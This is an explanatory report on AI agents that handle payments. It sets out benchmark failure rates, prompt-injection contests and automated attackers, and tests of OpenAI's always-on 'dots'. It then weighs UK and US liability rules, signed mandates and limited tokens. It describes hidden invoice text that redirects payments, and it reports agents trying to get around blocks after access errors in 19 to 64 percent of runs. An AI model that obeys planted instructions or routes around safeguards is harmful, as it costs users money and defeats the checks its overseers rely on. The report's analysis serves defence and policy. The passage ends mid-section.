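OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a set of tasks in realistic workplace software, including email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales programs. OpenAI made the tasks hard on purpose, with ambiguous instructions, easily confused items and complicated permissions, but every task can be completed safely. The agent fails if it causes something the user didn't want, such as an unapproved purchase or a leak of private data.

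OpenAI tested each model with and without a confirmation policy, a set of instructions telling an agent when to stop and get the user's approval. Users get the policy by default. The table compares GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, with GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest version of the previous model. Figures are percentages. Each type of failure seems to have its own set of tasks, since the rate for transactions is higher than the overall rate.

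| Failure | Sol, no policy | Sol, with policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
| Unauthorized transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data sent where it shouldn't go | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Unauthorized message to an outsider | 12.9 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Security weakened | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

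Without the confirmation policy, the rate of unauthorized transactions fell from 38.0 percent in the older model to 6.8 percent in the newer one. This was the most striking improvement, but users would not have seen it because they already had the policy. With the policy, the rate fell by about two fifths, from 7.4 to 4.3 percent. Instructions to ask first had already cut the older model's rate from 38.0 to 7.4 percent.

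OpenAI doesn't give the number of tasks, so small differences may be noise. Astra leaked data slightly more often with the policy than without it, but the policy probably made no difference there.

OpenAI chose these tasks because agents are likely to make mistakes on them, so the 4.3 percent figure does not show how often an agent ordering groceries would overspend. Fraud affects about one debit purchase in a thousand, and a card network could not tolerate unauthorized transactions on 4.3 percent of purchases.

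Another test began just after a warning or an access error had blocked the agent. Sol looked for a way around the block in 64 percent of runs and Astra in 19 percent. The stakes were mostly low, and OpenAI ran the test without the outside controls that might have stopped the agent. Even so, an agent that looks for a way around a block in about one in five runs needs some other limit on what it can do.

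### Attacks from public contests

Much of the evidence on prompt injection comes from Gray Swan, a security company that runs public contests in attacking AI models. *How vulnerable are AI agents to indirect prompt injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on one of these contests. Participants made 272,000 attempts against 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times, or about once in 31 attempts. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes co-wrote the paper. The overall rate pools attempts by skilled and unskilled attackers on strong and weak models, so it doesn't describe any one product.

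Gray Swan takes attacks from its contests that worked on many models and turns them into a benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing models. It replays the attacks while an agent writes code, uses software tools or operates a computer through its screen. Each attack is meant to make the agent do something harmful and hard to undo, such as sending money or deleting data. The usual score is the chance that at least one of 15 attempts at a scenario succeeds, averaged over all the scenarios. GPT-6 Astra scored 8.5 percent, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0 percent.

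Anthropic has published two different scores for Claude Opus 5. The July *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 reports 2.0 percent. The September *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Fable 5.1, reports 4.8 percent for Opus 5.

In between, Gray Swan added material from a newer contest, which expanded the benchmark from 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks to 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks. Anthropic also began running the tests with its standard misuse filters on. When a filter flags a request as possible hacking, it passes the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model that is easier to fool.

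The new attacks are probably the main reason for the higher score. GPT-5.6 Sol does not pass requests to an older Claude model, and its score rose too, from 20.0 percent in Anthropic's July comparison to 27.0 percent in OpenAI's September one. Anthropic also found that passing requests to older models did not make Fable 5 or Fable 5.1 easier to attack on this benchmark.

| Success within 15 attempts, percent | Smaller benchmark (1,130 attacks) | Larger benchmark (about 1,800 attacks) |
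|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0 | 27.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | – | 8.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5 | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 4.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | – | 6.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | – | 1.0 |

Comparing Opus 5's 2.0 percent with Astra's 8.5 percent would therefore exaggerate the gap. Comparing 4.8 percent with 8.5 percent is fairer but still rough, because OpenAI tested a version of Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic left off its specific protections against prompt injection. The newest models may do better. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the successor to Fable 5.1 came out on November 9.

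The scores also don't show how much the risk varies between scenarios. In July, 3.1 percent of single attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded. If every attempt in every scenario had the same chance, at least one of 15 would succeed with probability 1 − 0.969¹⁵, or about 38 percent. The actual figure was 20.0 percent, most likely because some scenarios are easy to attack and others are nearly immune. An attacker who knows which tasks are weak can do much better than the average, as thieves do when they pick shops with poor checks.

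### Claude with and without safeguards

Anthropic runs two main defenses around its agents, and an attack has to get past both. Probes scan whatever the agent reads, such as a web page or a file, and flag text that looks like a planted instruction. A separate classifier checks what the agent is about to do and blocks actions that seem dangerous. Anthropic calls the combination auto mode.

The table shows the percentage of attempts that succeeded, first without these defenses and then with them. The browsing tests used auto mode, while the others used only the probes. All figures are for models that reason at length before acting, because Gray Swan later found that it had mislabeled some of the runs without such reasoning.

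| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browsing, July | 31.5 → 0.08 | 3.70 → 0 | – |
| Browsing, September | – | 2.09 → 0 | 2.64 → 0 |
| Operating a computer, July | 7.14 → 5.11 | 0.54 → 0.25 | – |
| Operating a computer, September | – | 0.18 → 0.18 | 0.07 → 0.07 |
| Coding, July | 7.03 → 2.09 | 0.56 → 0.18 | – |
| Coding, September | – | 2.68 → 0.39 | 9.26 → 2.05 |
| Coding, stronger attacker, September | – | 90.93 → 18.21 | 56.87 → 12.80 |

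Auto mode stopped almost all attacks in the browsing tests. With Opus 4.8, attackers succeeded in 81 of 129 test environments without safeguards and in one with safeguards. The zeros in the September result offer only limited reassurance, because Anthropic had developed those attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and the attackers could not adapt them to the newer models.

The coding and computer tests used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its failures and gets 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic's models have improved quickly on this kind of test. VentureBeat reported that in February 2026 an attacker with 200 attempts could get past Opus 4.6 78.6 percent of the time when the model was using a computer, and 57.1 percent with safeguards on. In July, Shade succeeded against Opus 5 in one of 14 computer scenarios.

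Gray Swan then built a stronger version of Shade for coding by training it longer and on more varied attacks. In the same 40 scenarios, its success rate against Opus 5 was 90.93 percent, compared with 2.68 percent for the older attacker. Opus 5's measured failure rate thus rose more than thirtyfold without the model itself getting worse. With the probes on, the new attacker still succeeded in 18.21 percent of attempts and at least once in every scenario.

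Anthropic regards the stronger attacker as a stress test and doesn't expect real attackers to do as well. Shade refined its attacks on the same scenarios used in the test, while a real attacker usually doesn't know how the target has set up its agent and risks detection with every attempt. This reasoning is fair for a company's private systems but weaker for a consumer product, because an attacker can open an account, practice on their own copy of the agent and send only the attacks that work.

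The coding results also show one safeguard undermining another. Anthropic's misuse filters often flag coding tasks as hacking, and in the stronger test they sent about 64 percent of Fable 5.1's requests to Opus 4.8. Attacks succeeded only on those requests, and on none of the 2,826 that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The filters guard against users who want help with hacking, but they also send honest users' tasks to a model that is easier to attack. Anthropic says it is working on how the filters interact.

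OpenAI's results depend just as heavily on the attacker. GPT-Red, an automated attacker built by OpenAI, found a successful attack on the older GPT-5.1 in 84 percent of scenarios, compared with 13 percent for human testers.

### Dots, the agents that never log off

On September 29, 2026, OpenAI added an appendix about dots, a new product, to the Astra card. A dot is an always-on agent that runs on GPT-6 Astra and has its own cloud computer and browser. It handles recurring work and reaches its user by text message, email or Slack. Because a dot keeps reading new messages even when no one is watching, it will meet more planted instructions than an agent that works only on request.

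OpenAI tested this with GPT-Red. In each of 100 runs, a dot received 500 simulated emails, 166 of them attacks meant to make it reveal private information, forward mail or redirect payments. GPT-Red had information about the dot's confirmation policy and tools. None of the 16,600 attack emails succeeded. In the runs OpenAI inspected, dots commonly flagged the suspicious requests and told or asked the user before doing anything risky.

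In a second test, GPT-Red worked on one email at a time and rewrote it after seeing how the dot responded. Each new version went to a dot with no memory of the earlier versions. None of the 2,638 valid attempts succeeded.

Human testers, who posed as coworkers, online marketplaces and other agents, found more problems than GPT-Red did. Dots resisted hidden instructions and malicious attachments and generally didn't send data to outside addresses, but the testers found weaknesses in how Dots handled sensitive information and when Dots asked for approval. OpenAI rewrote the confirmation policy and retested some of the scenarios, and the changes fixed the problems in those.

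OpenAI released dots with some known weaknesses because it judged that they were hard to exploit. Most attacks required a lot of preparation and either a user who had given the dot very broad permission or advanced techniques spanning several programs. They were also often hard to reproduce.

This is a sensible argument for tolerating some residual risk, but it is based entirely on how hard the attacks are and leaves out how much a successful one might cost. It also isn't very reassuring that an attack is hard to reproduce, because a thief can send an email that works one time in 50 to thousands of people for almost nothing.

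The rest of the appendix is mostly about dots overstepping without an attacker. Dots failed severely in 0.84 percent of runs on a harder selection of the office tasks. When OpenAI changed a dot's permissions or the scope of its task partway through, the dot adapted correctly in 45 of 49 cases, including all 17 in which the permission change was explicit. In a test that followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, dots ignored a message board full of improper instructions.

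Dots did less well on long sequences of work. OpenAI gave them series of related tasks in which the limits of their authority shifted, often without notice. No run caused severe harm, but 8.6 percent of runs with seven tasks and 19.7 percent of runs with twelve contained a moderate violation, such as carrying information from one task into an unrelated one.

Some increase is inevitable because more tasks mean more chances to fail. If each task carried the same risk, a rate of 8.6 percent over seven tasks would imply about 1.3 percent per task and about 14 percent over twelve. The observed rate is higher, which may mean that dots lose track of their limits as tasks accumulate. The difference could also be chance, but it deserves a longer test because an agent that runs continuously will do many more than twelve tasks.

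### What zero successes can show

The true success rate can be above zero even if a test records no successes. If that rate is p and the attempts are independent, the probability of no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5 percent gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with the result, roughly 3/n. For 16,600 emails, the limit is about 0.018 percent, or one in 5,500.

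The emails may not have been independent, though. All 166 attack emails in a run went to the same dot, and if the early ones made it more cautious, the later ones tested very little. In the extreme case, only the 100 runs count as separate trials, and the true share of runs with at least one success could be as high as about 3 percent.

The failure rate per email would depend on how many attacks succeed in a bad run. If only one of the 166 emails succeeds in each of the 3 percent of runs that go bad, the rate is still about 0.018 percent. If all 166 succeed, it is 3 percent.

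The gap matters for a consumer product. If ten million people used an agent and each received one attack a month, a 0.018 percent success rate would mean up to 1,800 successful attacks a month. If 3 percent of those users had an agent that would obey any attack, there could be up to 300,000. The true number could also be close to zero. OpenAI could narrow the range with more runs, but showing that fewer than one attack in a million succeeds would take about three million independent attacks with no successes.

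More runs don't test attacks that the attacker didn't think of. OpenAI had also used GPT-Red to train Astra, so the model had practice against this kind of opponent, and human testers found ways to exploit dots. Anthropic's results also show that a perfect score against one attacker doesn't carry over to the next. VentureBeat reported that Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a coding test in February. By September, the stronger Shade beat Opus 5 in all 40 of its coding scenarios and Fable 5.1 in 38. The tests differed, so this doesn't prove that Opus 4.6 was weak.

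### From success rates to losses

The Federal Reserve can report that fraud costs 8 to 9 cents per debit card purchase because issuers count the actual losses. For agents, someone would have to build the figure from its parts. Let a be the average number of attacks an agent meets per task, s the share of attacks that succeed and L the average loss from a success. Then

expected loss per task = a × s × L.

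Developers measure only s, and only in tests. It is the easiest part to measure because they can run the attacks themselves. To find a and L, they would have to watch what happens to real users and ask what they lost.

Attack success rates alone are not enough to estimate losses. A single Gray Swan attack on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1 percent of the time. At that rate, if one task in 100 met an attack and each success cost $8,500, agents would lose 8.5 cents per task, about the same as debit cards. An average of $8,500 per success seems a comfortable limit for an agent that buys groceries. The stronger Shade attacker, however, succeeded against the same model 12.8 percent of the time, even with probes on. At the same attack frequency, an average cost of only about $66 per success would produce the same loss per task.

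The three parts also affect one another. Attackers will lose interest in agents that rarely obey them, so a fall in s may also lower a. But they will gain interest as more people let agents use their cards and email accounts, which could raise a even if the models keep improving. They will also look for victims with more to lose. A success rate measured in a test doesn't account for these changes.

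Even a correct average could mislead a firm setting aside money for losses. Anthropic points out that one email sent to a thousand inboxes can compromise every agent that summarizes it. Losses might therefore be negligible for eleven months and very large in the twelfth.

The same gaps affect the figures for mistakes agents make without an attacker, but here OpenAI has something closer to an everyday rate. It took about 50,000 tasks from its employees' use of Codex, its coding agent, simulated how newer models would have handled them, and counted the serious problems. It flagged 66 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42 for GPT-6 Sol, a less capable relative of Astra. In a similar exercise, Astra had about 53 percent fewer serious problems than GPT-5.6 Sol.

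Forty-two flags is about one for every 1,200 tasks, a rate close to the share of debit purchases that are fraudulent. The similarity doesn't mean much yet, because the flags have no dollar value and OpenAI's engineers are not typical customers. But the rate comes from ordinary work rather than tests designed to make agents fail, and if developers recorded what each failure cost, they could calculate the average loss per task in dollars.

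### Asking the user

A confirmation policy for an agent works roughly like step-up authentication for a card payment. Most actions go through without a prompt, and the risky ones wait for a person to confirm them. As with the European rule for when to challenge a buyer, asking is worthwhile only if the loss it prevents outweighs the trouble it causes.

The main difference between a payment challenge and an agent's approval request is what the person has to do. A cardholder who gets a challenge proves their identity, and a thief without the phone or fingerprint usually fails, however inattentive the real customer is. An agent's user has already proved their identity, so their approval is useful only if they read the request and notice when something is wrong with it.

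People who see many approval requests may stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. A high approval rate isn't enough to show that this has happened, because if only one request in 1,000 is bad, a perfectly careful user will still approve 99.9 percent of them. The relevant measure is the share of bad requests that users refuse. OpenAI's failure rates with the confirmation policy don't show this share, because they measure the agent's behavior and not the user's. A developer could estimate it by occasionally showing volunteers a harmless fake request, such as a purchase from a shop they never mentioned, and counting how many refuse it.

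If attention fades, asking the user more often can make things worse. In this invented example, an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them bad, and each request takes the user 15 seconds.

| Policy | Bad actions the user sees | Share the user catches | Bad actions stopped | User's time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about the 200 riskiest actions | 8 | 90 percent | 7.2 | 50 minutes |
| Ask about every action | 10 | 30 percent | 3 | 42 hours |

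The shorter list stops more than twice as many bad actions, even though it misses two of them. This result depends on how well the agent picks the 200 actions, which is a weakness of leaving the choice to the agent. With a card payment, the issuer uses a model to decide whether to challenge the buyer, and the thief has no control over that decision. An agent that has fallen for a planted instruction may also fail to recognize that it should ask.

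The benefit of asking users for confirmation also shrinks as models improve. For every 100 of OpenAI's difficult transaction tasks, the confirmation policy prevented about 31 unauthorized transactions by GPT-5.6 Sol but only two or three by GPT-6 Astra. If Astra interrupts its user about as often as Sol did, each interruption prevents far fewer unauthorized transactions on average, and would prevent fewer still on ordinary tasks.

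Both companies have started to give more of the checking to a second model. Anthropic has made auto mode the default in Claude Code, its coding agent, so a classifier screens risky actions without waiting for the user. OpenAI's equivalent, auto-review, can block an action and tell the agent not to try anything similar. Screening by a model is closer to a bank's fraud score, and it brings back the problem of false declines. OpenAI therefore tested auto-review not only on planted bad actions but also on 5,000 ordinary requests from employees' dots, to see how many it refused. Auto-review did slightly worse when it was unclear whether the user had authorized the action, which is also when a person's answer is most useful.

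European payment rules tie each approval code to one amount and payee, and a similar approach could make that answer more reliable. The payment software, rather than the agent, could fill in the shop's name and the price on the confirmation screen, since an agent under an attacker's influence might describe the purchase wrongly. This would be fairly easy for a pair of sneakers but much harder for an email with a long attachment, because the user would have to read the whole document to know what they were approving.

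## Who pays when an AI agent makes a bad payment

Confirmation requests and better models reduce the number of bad payments, but someone has to bear the remaining losses. For card fraud, laws and network rules mostly settle in advance who does. The first test is usually whether a person authorized the payment, which is hard to determine when the person left the decision to an agent.

### An invoice with hidden text

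Arzu Abbasova's commentary for RUSI gives the example of a very small British business that lets an agent pay routine invoices under £1,000. A thief emails an invoice containing hidden text that tells the agent to use new bank details, and the agent sends the money to the thief. The owner never clicked a bad link or approved the payment. Suppose the invoice was for £800.

Under Britain's Payment Services Regulations 2017, a payment is authorized only if the customer consented to it, and banks must promptly refund unauthorized payments. But customers can consent in advance, without approving each payment. If an AI agent pays a thief, the bank can argue that the agent's owner consented when she set it up. The owner can answer that she consented only to paying her suppliers.

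The outcome could depend on her exact instructions. "Pay my existing suppliers at the account details on file" excludes this payment, while "pay any invoice under £1,000" arguably includes it. The bank may not have seen her instructions, so it can't easily tell which case applies.

If the payment was authorized, the owner could claim under the refund scheme for APP fraud, which covers businesses this small. Its rules require the thief to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to the wrong recipient. Here the thief deceived only the software, which may not count as deceiving a consumer.

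There is a fair argument that tricking a firm's AI agent with a fake invoice should count as deceiving the firm. If the thief had sent the same invoice to the firm's bookkeeper, few people would deny that the thief had deceived the firm, even though the owner never saw the invoice. Banks could reply that a bookkeeper can at least read a scam warning and stop, and that banks shouldn't pay for flaws in software they didn't choose and can't inspect.

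| How the law classifies the payment | What the business gets back | Who bears the £800 loss |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorized | £800 | Its bank |
| Authorized, and the refund scheme covers deceived software | £700, if the bank holds back the full £100 | The two banks (£350 each) and the business (£100) |
| Authorized, and the scheme doesn't cover deceived software | Nothing | The business |

In all three cases the business still owes its real supplier £800, so in the last one it pays £1,600 for £800 of goods.

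The law is clearer when the software only gives advice. After the shoe brand Russell & Bromley collapsed in January 2026 and its website closed, thieves set up copies of the site. The scam-checking service Ask Silver found that ChatGPT included some of the copies in its shopping answers. A customer who sends a bank transfer to one of those sites has personally fallen for the thief's lie, so the case fits the scheme's definition.

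The UK government's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), which ran from July 14 to October 6, acknowledges that the 2017 regulations predate AI agents. It asks whether the rules on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorized payments need updating, but doesn't propose an answer. The government plans to replace the detailed rules on strong customer authentication with more flexible ones. It also intends to give payment firms a legal right to set up a mandate for a series of payments from a customer's account, which could give an agent narrower access than a full login.

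Changing the 2017 regulations wouldn't by itself settle the second question, because the refund scheme has its own definition of a scam. The PSR's consultation on refund policy, scheduled for December, would be a natural place to say whether a thief can "deceive" a customer through the customer's software.

### Lending a card under American law

*Agentic AI Payments* (2026) is a paper from the Consumer Bankers Association, a trade group for American retail banks, that grew out of a symposium with banks, card networks, AI developers and consumer groups. The main legal concern it raises is an exception to Regulation E's limits on debit card losses.

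The limits apply only to unauthorized transfers. If a cardholder lends a debit card to a nephew to buy groceries and he buys a television, the law treats that purchase as authorized, and the cardholder bears the whole loss. The cardholder is protected only from purchases the nephew makes after the bank has been told that he no longer has permission. This is reasonable enough, since it was the cardholder who chose to trust him with the card.

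Nobody yet knows whether connecting an agent to an account counts as lending someone the card. If it does, a customer whose agent orders 500 apples instead of 5 may have to pay for all of them. The bank must prove that a transfer was authorized, but it might be able to do that just by showing that the customer connected the agent.

The exception doesn't apply if someone obtains the card by fraud or robbery. A customer whose agent followed instructions planted by a thief could therefore argue that the thief got into the account by fraud. The bank could reply that the thief never had the card details, and that the agent had them with the customer's permission. Both arguments are plausible, and a court would have to decide.

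Credit cards raise a similar problem. The $50 limit on a cardholder's liability doesn't apply if the person or agent using the card had "apparent authority," which roughly means that the cardholder's own conduct made it look as though they had permission. Giving an agent a card number and telling it to shop looks a lot like that. The networks' zero-liability promises raise the same question, because they too cover only unauthorized purchases.

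The customer probably can't cancel the purchase by saying that no human agreed to it. Most states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which two pieces of software can form a contract even if no person reviewed what they did. The customer could in theory sue the agent's developer for supplying a defective product, but people at the symposium doubted that many customers would do so over small sums, since lawsuits are expensive and most online services require arbitration.

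### Theft, deception and misunderstanding

The rules treat the invoice and the 500 apples differently. The table gives the likely result for a consumer in each case.

| | A thief steals the agent's login or payment credential | Planted text deceives the agent | The agent misreads its instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| British bank transfer | Unauthorized, so the bank refunds it | Unclear | Probably authorized, with no refund because nobody committed fraud |
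| American debit card | Probably unauthorized, so the usual limits apply | Unclear | The customer probably pays |
| American credit card | Probably unauthorized, so the customer owes at most $50 | Unclear | Depends on whether the agent had apparent authority |

Theft is the easiest case because the thief never had permission. Reshmi Suresh, who runs agentic commerce at Worldpay, says in *Agentic commerce liability is still being written* that the card industry handles outright fraud reasonably well. Worldpay is a payment processor that advocates for merchants. If the agent has authenticated properly and pays with a valid token (a substitute for the card number), the card issuer generally bears the fraud loss, as it does for other authenticated token payments.

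It is harder to decide who pays when an agent misreads the user's instructions, because everyone else may have done their job. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, describes an agent with $5,000 to book a family vacation. It buys nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend, books a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts an offer without checked bags from the airline's own agent. The user authorized the spending and the merchants supplied what the agent ordered, so a claim of fraud or non-delivery would fail.

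It can also be hard to tell whether an agent misread a request or was disloyal. If a hotel chain pays the agent's developer for bookings, the agent may have understood the request and still picked the wrong hotel. A human agent generally has to disclose such a conflict and get the client's consent. The Consumer Bankers Association says it is unclear whether software owes the same duty. One proposal from its symposium was to ban kickbacks, as American law already does for mortgage-related services.

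### American Express's promise

On April 14, 2026, American Express promised to protect customers from charges caused by an agent's errors. This goes further than anything Visa or Mastercard has offered, but American Express' *The next generation of commerce* attaches several conditions:

- The customer must use a US credit card that American Express itself issued.
- The developer must have registered the agent with American Express and connected it to the company's developer kit.
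- The agent must have sent American Express an authenticated record of what the customer asked for.
- The purchase must differ from that record.
- The customer must first try to return the purchase, where that is possible.

American Express would then cover the full price and other reasonable costs that the error directly caused. If a customer asks for size 10 sneakers and the agent buys size 8, the claim should be simple. If the customer asks for the "best" sneakers under $100, American Express may refuse the claim, because it can't verify whether the agent chose wrongly.

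The promise might also help when planted text makes an agent buy something the customer didn't request, such as a gift card instead of sneakers. If a fake shop takes the order for the right sneakers and never ships them, the purchase matches the request, so the customer would have to use the ordinary dispute process. The promise doesn't cover the British invoice, because the agent paid it by bank transfer.

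In May 2026 the protection was not yet in force. American Express said it would provide it "in the future," and had not yet published the full terms or the list of registered agents. It was also still writing the specification for registering an agent, and no agent could qualify without it.

*American Express releases tools to build AI payments* (Kubinec, 2026) reports why the company thinks it can afford this. Luke Gebb, American Express's head of global innovation, said that the company already has staff and systems for handling disputes, that agents will improve, and that confident customers will make more purchases.

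Whether American Express can profitably refund agents' mistakes depends on the error rate. Suppose it makes $1 on each $80 agent purchase, and half of mistaken purchases can't be returned. If 1 percent of purchases go wrong, refunds cost 0.01 × 0.5 × $80, or 40 cents per purchase, and the company still makes money. It breaks even at an error rate of 2.5 percent. GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3 percent of OpenAI's deliberately difficult tasks. At that rate, refunds would cost $1.72 per purchase. Ordinary shopping should go wrong less often, and the exclusion for vague requests removes some of the hardest cases from coverage.

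The promise covers only the cardholder. Suresh notes that it leaves open how much the merchant has to absorb when the dispute is about the agent's behavior.

### What the card networks have settled

Under card rules, either the cardholder starts a payment or the merchant starts it with permission the cardholder gave earlier, as with a subscription. The law firm FBT Gibbons explains that a purchase by an agent fits neither category. If it counts as the cardholder's, the issuer is likely to demand an identity check, because the agent connects from a data center and doesn't type like a person. The agent can't pass a check that requires a fingerprint. If the purchase counts as the merchant's, the network needs a link to an earlier payment that the cardholder authenticated, and none exists if the agent chose a shop the cardholder had never used.

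| | Arrangements for agents | Who pays if the agent misreads its instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Visa | Since April 2026, its rulebook has required an identity check to Visa's specifications and a token issued for the purpose | Unsettled |
| Mastercard | A program called Agent Pay, with its own tokens and a framework for merchants. Its public processing rules don't mention agents | Unsettled |
| American Express | A developer kit and the promised error protection | American Express, if the claim meets its conditions |
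| EMVCo, which maintains the technical standards behind chip cards | A task force on how its standards could support agent payments | No rule so far |

FBT Gibbons considers the difference between Visa and Mastercard significant because a dispute over a Visa payment now has express rules to start from. Those rules help establish which agent made the purchase and whether it used the right credential, but they don't establish whether it bought the right thing. Suresh says that there is no liability shift for agents yet, and that only the card networks can create one on a large scale.

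### Signed mandates and limited tokens

Technology companies and card networks are building two tools that could make such a shift workable. A signed mandate records what the user allowed, and a token limits what the agent can spend.

A digital signature is a code computed from a message with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the message and whether it has changed since. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses two signed records, an intent mandate and a cart mandate. The intent mandate sets out what the agent may buy, such as black sneakers in size 10, for at most $90, by Friday. The cart mandate then records the pair the agent found and its price, say $80 at a particular shop.

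In a protocol from Stripe and OpenAI, the agent pays with a token that is valid for only one merchant and one cart total, and the AI model never gets the real card number. If planted text leads the agent to try to spend $500 at another shop, the payment fails because neither the merchant nor the amount matches the token. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol also rejects spending beyond the user's limits before the issuer approves it, and keeps a record for the merchant.

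Unlike a confirmation policy, these limits don't depend on the agent noticing the attack. They also cap losses, because an agent that can make n payments of up to m each can lose at most n × m. If the British business allows 10 payments a month of up to £1,000, a thief could take at most £10,000 in a month. If the bank also restricts the agent to saved suppliers at saved account numbers, the hidden text can't make it pay a new account. An invoice from a dishonest saved supplier would still get through, and the owner would have to approve each new supplier herself.

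How much a mandate can prove depends on its wording. If the vacation mandate gives the dates, it proves that the agent booked the wrong weekend, but if it specifies only "near the beach," the two sides can argue about whether 40 minutes counts as near. Wagman adds that a signature can't show that the agent acted in the user's interest. She wants mandates to record the user's priorities and when the agent should stop, for example to ask before buying anything nonrefundable.

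Merchants want this evidence partly to protect themselves from customers. Suresh expects some people to regret a purchase and falsely claim that their agent acted outside their instructions. She says the outcome of such a dispute is uncertain without a mandate, and issuers tend to side with the cardholder. A mandate would let the merchant show that the customer asked for exactly those sneakers.

A user could lose all these protections if the agent pays another way. For example, Coinbase's x402 protocol lets an agent pay in stablecoins, digital tokens meant to keep a steady value against a currency such as the dollar. The payment settles at once, and the user has no right to a chargeback. Stablecoin issuers can sometimes freeze or reverse a payment, but usually only when a court or the police ask them to. An agent told to minimize fees might pay this way to save a small amount, leaving its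 user with no practical way to get the money back after a mistake.

### Who should bear the loss

American banks have so far responded mainly by restricting or blocking outside agents. *Citi and Bank of America restrict AI agents from accessing accounts* (Albu, 2026) reports that Citi doesn't let these agents log in or make transactions, though customers can share read-only data with some providers. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, and is limiting agents while it works out who is liable. JPMorgan is blocking them until it has built its own protections.

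In November, JPMorgan, Citi and Bank of America warned customers that they might have to pay for their AI agents' mistakes (Hindustan Times, *JPMorgan, Citi, Bank of America warn customers they could be liable*, 2026). California is examining whether major banks are unfairly shifting these losses to customers (PYMNTS, *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers*, 2026).

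The banks also have reason to be cautious because an agent could move idle money to an account that pays interest. Albu cites an estimate by Apollo's chief economist that paying 3 percent on accounts that now earn nothing would cost JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo $47 billion a year. The banks therefore gain from a ban even if agents become very reliable, though their worry about liability may still be sincere.

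Banks are badly placed to prevent an agent from misreading its instructions, since they can see what the agent spent but often not what the customer asked for. They are much better placed to stop invoice fraud. A bank can compare the payee's name with the account number, and British banks can now hold a suspicious transfer for up to 72 hours while they contact the customer. Making the customer bear every loss would remove much of banks' reason to do either.

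According to Suresh, merchants don't want any single party to bear an undue share of the losses. They can't see the customer's instructions either, unless someone passes them the mandate. But a shop can often take back unopened sneakers and resell them, which reduces an $80 loss to the cost of shipping. American Express's requirement to try a return first therefore makes sense, though it doesn't help with nonrefundable flights.

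Developers have accepted less responsibility than American Express. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet in November 2026, and its users must approve each purchase. According to Wagman, OpenAI's terms make merchants responsible for delivery and returns and let users dispute card charges as usual. Those provisions don't settle who pays for the agent's bad judgment. Each approval makes it harder for users to say they didn't authorize the purchase, even if they barely read the request.

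A developer can usually prevent an agent from misreading instructions more cheaply than anyone else can, because one improvement to the model reaches every user. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) reports that a New York enforcement attorney said AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. This is persuasive when the instructions were clear, but less so when a user asks for "something nice" and dislikes the result. It fails when users built the agent themselves, because there is no provider to charge.

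Consumer groups took part in the bankers' symposium, but its rules kept individual remarks anonymous, so the clearest public statements on the consumer side come from state officials. *New York's top financial regulator zeroing in on agentic commerce* (Pizzolato, 2026) reports that the regulator wants to keep long-standing consumer protections as AI use grows. Federal banking agencies, by contrast, have left AI agents out of their guidance, according to *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (Pape, 2026).

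A rough calculation for the invoice fraud shows why the loss shouldn't fall on a single party. Suppose one invoice in 1,000 leads an agent to pay a thief £800, an average loss of 80p per invoice. The costs and success rates below are invented.

| Precaution | Who takes it | Cost per invoice | Share of fraud stopped | Net saving per invoice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone the supplier about every invoice | Owner | £2.00 | 95 percent | −£1.24 |
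| Check the payee's name and hold mismatches | Bank | 2p | 60 percent | 46p |
| Make the agent ask before using new bank details | Developer | 5p | 90 percent | 67p |

The owner's phone calls stop the most fraud but cost more than they save. The developer's precaution is the best single choice. It leaves 8p of expected loss per invoice, and if the bank's check also stops 60 percent of that, adding the check saves nearly 5p per invoice at a cost of 2p. Both the precaution and the check are worth having, but neither the developer nor the bank has much reason to act if it never pays for the losses.

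A rule modeled on the 2015 shift to chip cards could give the developer, the bank and the owner each a reason to prevent bad payments. The developer would pay if its agent used new bank details without asking, the bank if it ignored a mismatched name, and the owner if she had switched off the safeguards. Mandates and payment records could show who had skipped a step, so most cases wouldn't need a lawsuit.

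Some people at the bankers' symposium doubted that regulators could produce the best behavior by shifting liability. The rule would be harder to write for misread instructions, where the missing precaution may have been clearer wording from the user. Even in the invoice example, an expected loss of about 3p per invoice would remain after the developer and the bank had both taken their precautions. Wagman argues that once the rules assign a risk to a party, that party can price and insure it.

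## Insurance and loss funds for AI agents

Card issuers cover much of their fraud losses with the fees on honest purchases. Insurers similarly collect a modest premium from many customers and pay the few who suffer a loss. A business that worries about its agent paying a thief's invoice might reasonably want insurance against that loss.

### What an insurer needs

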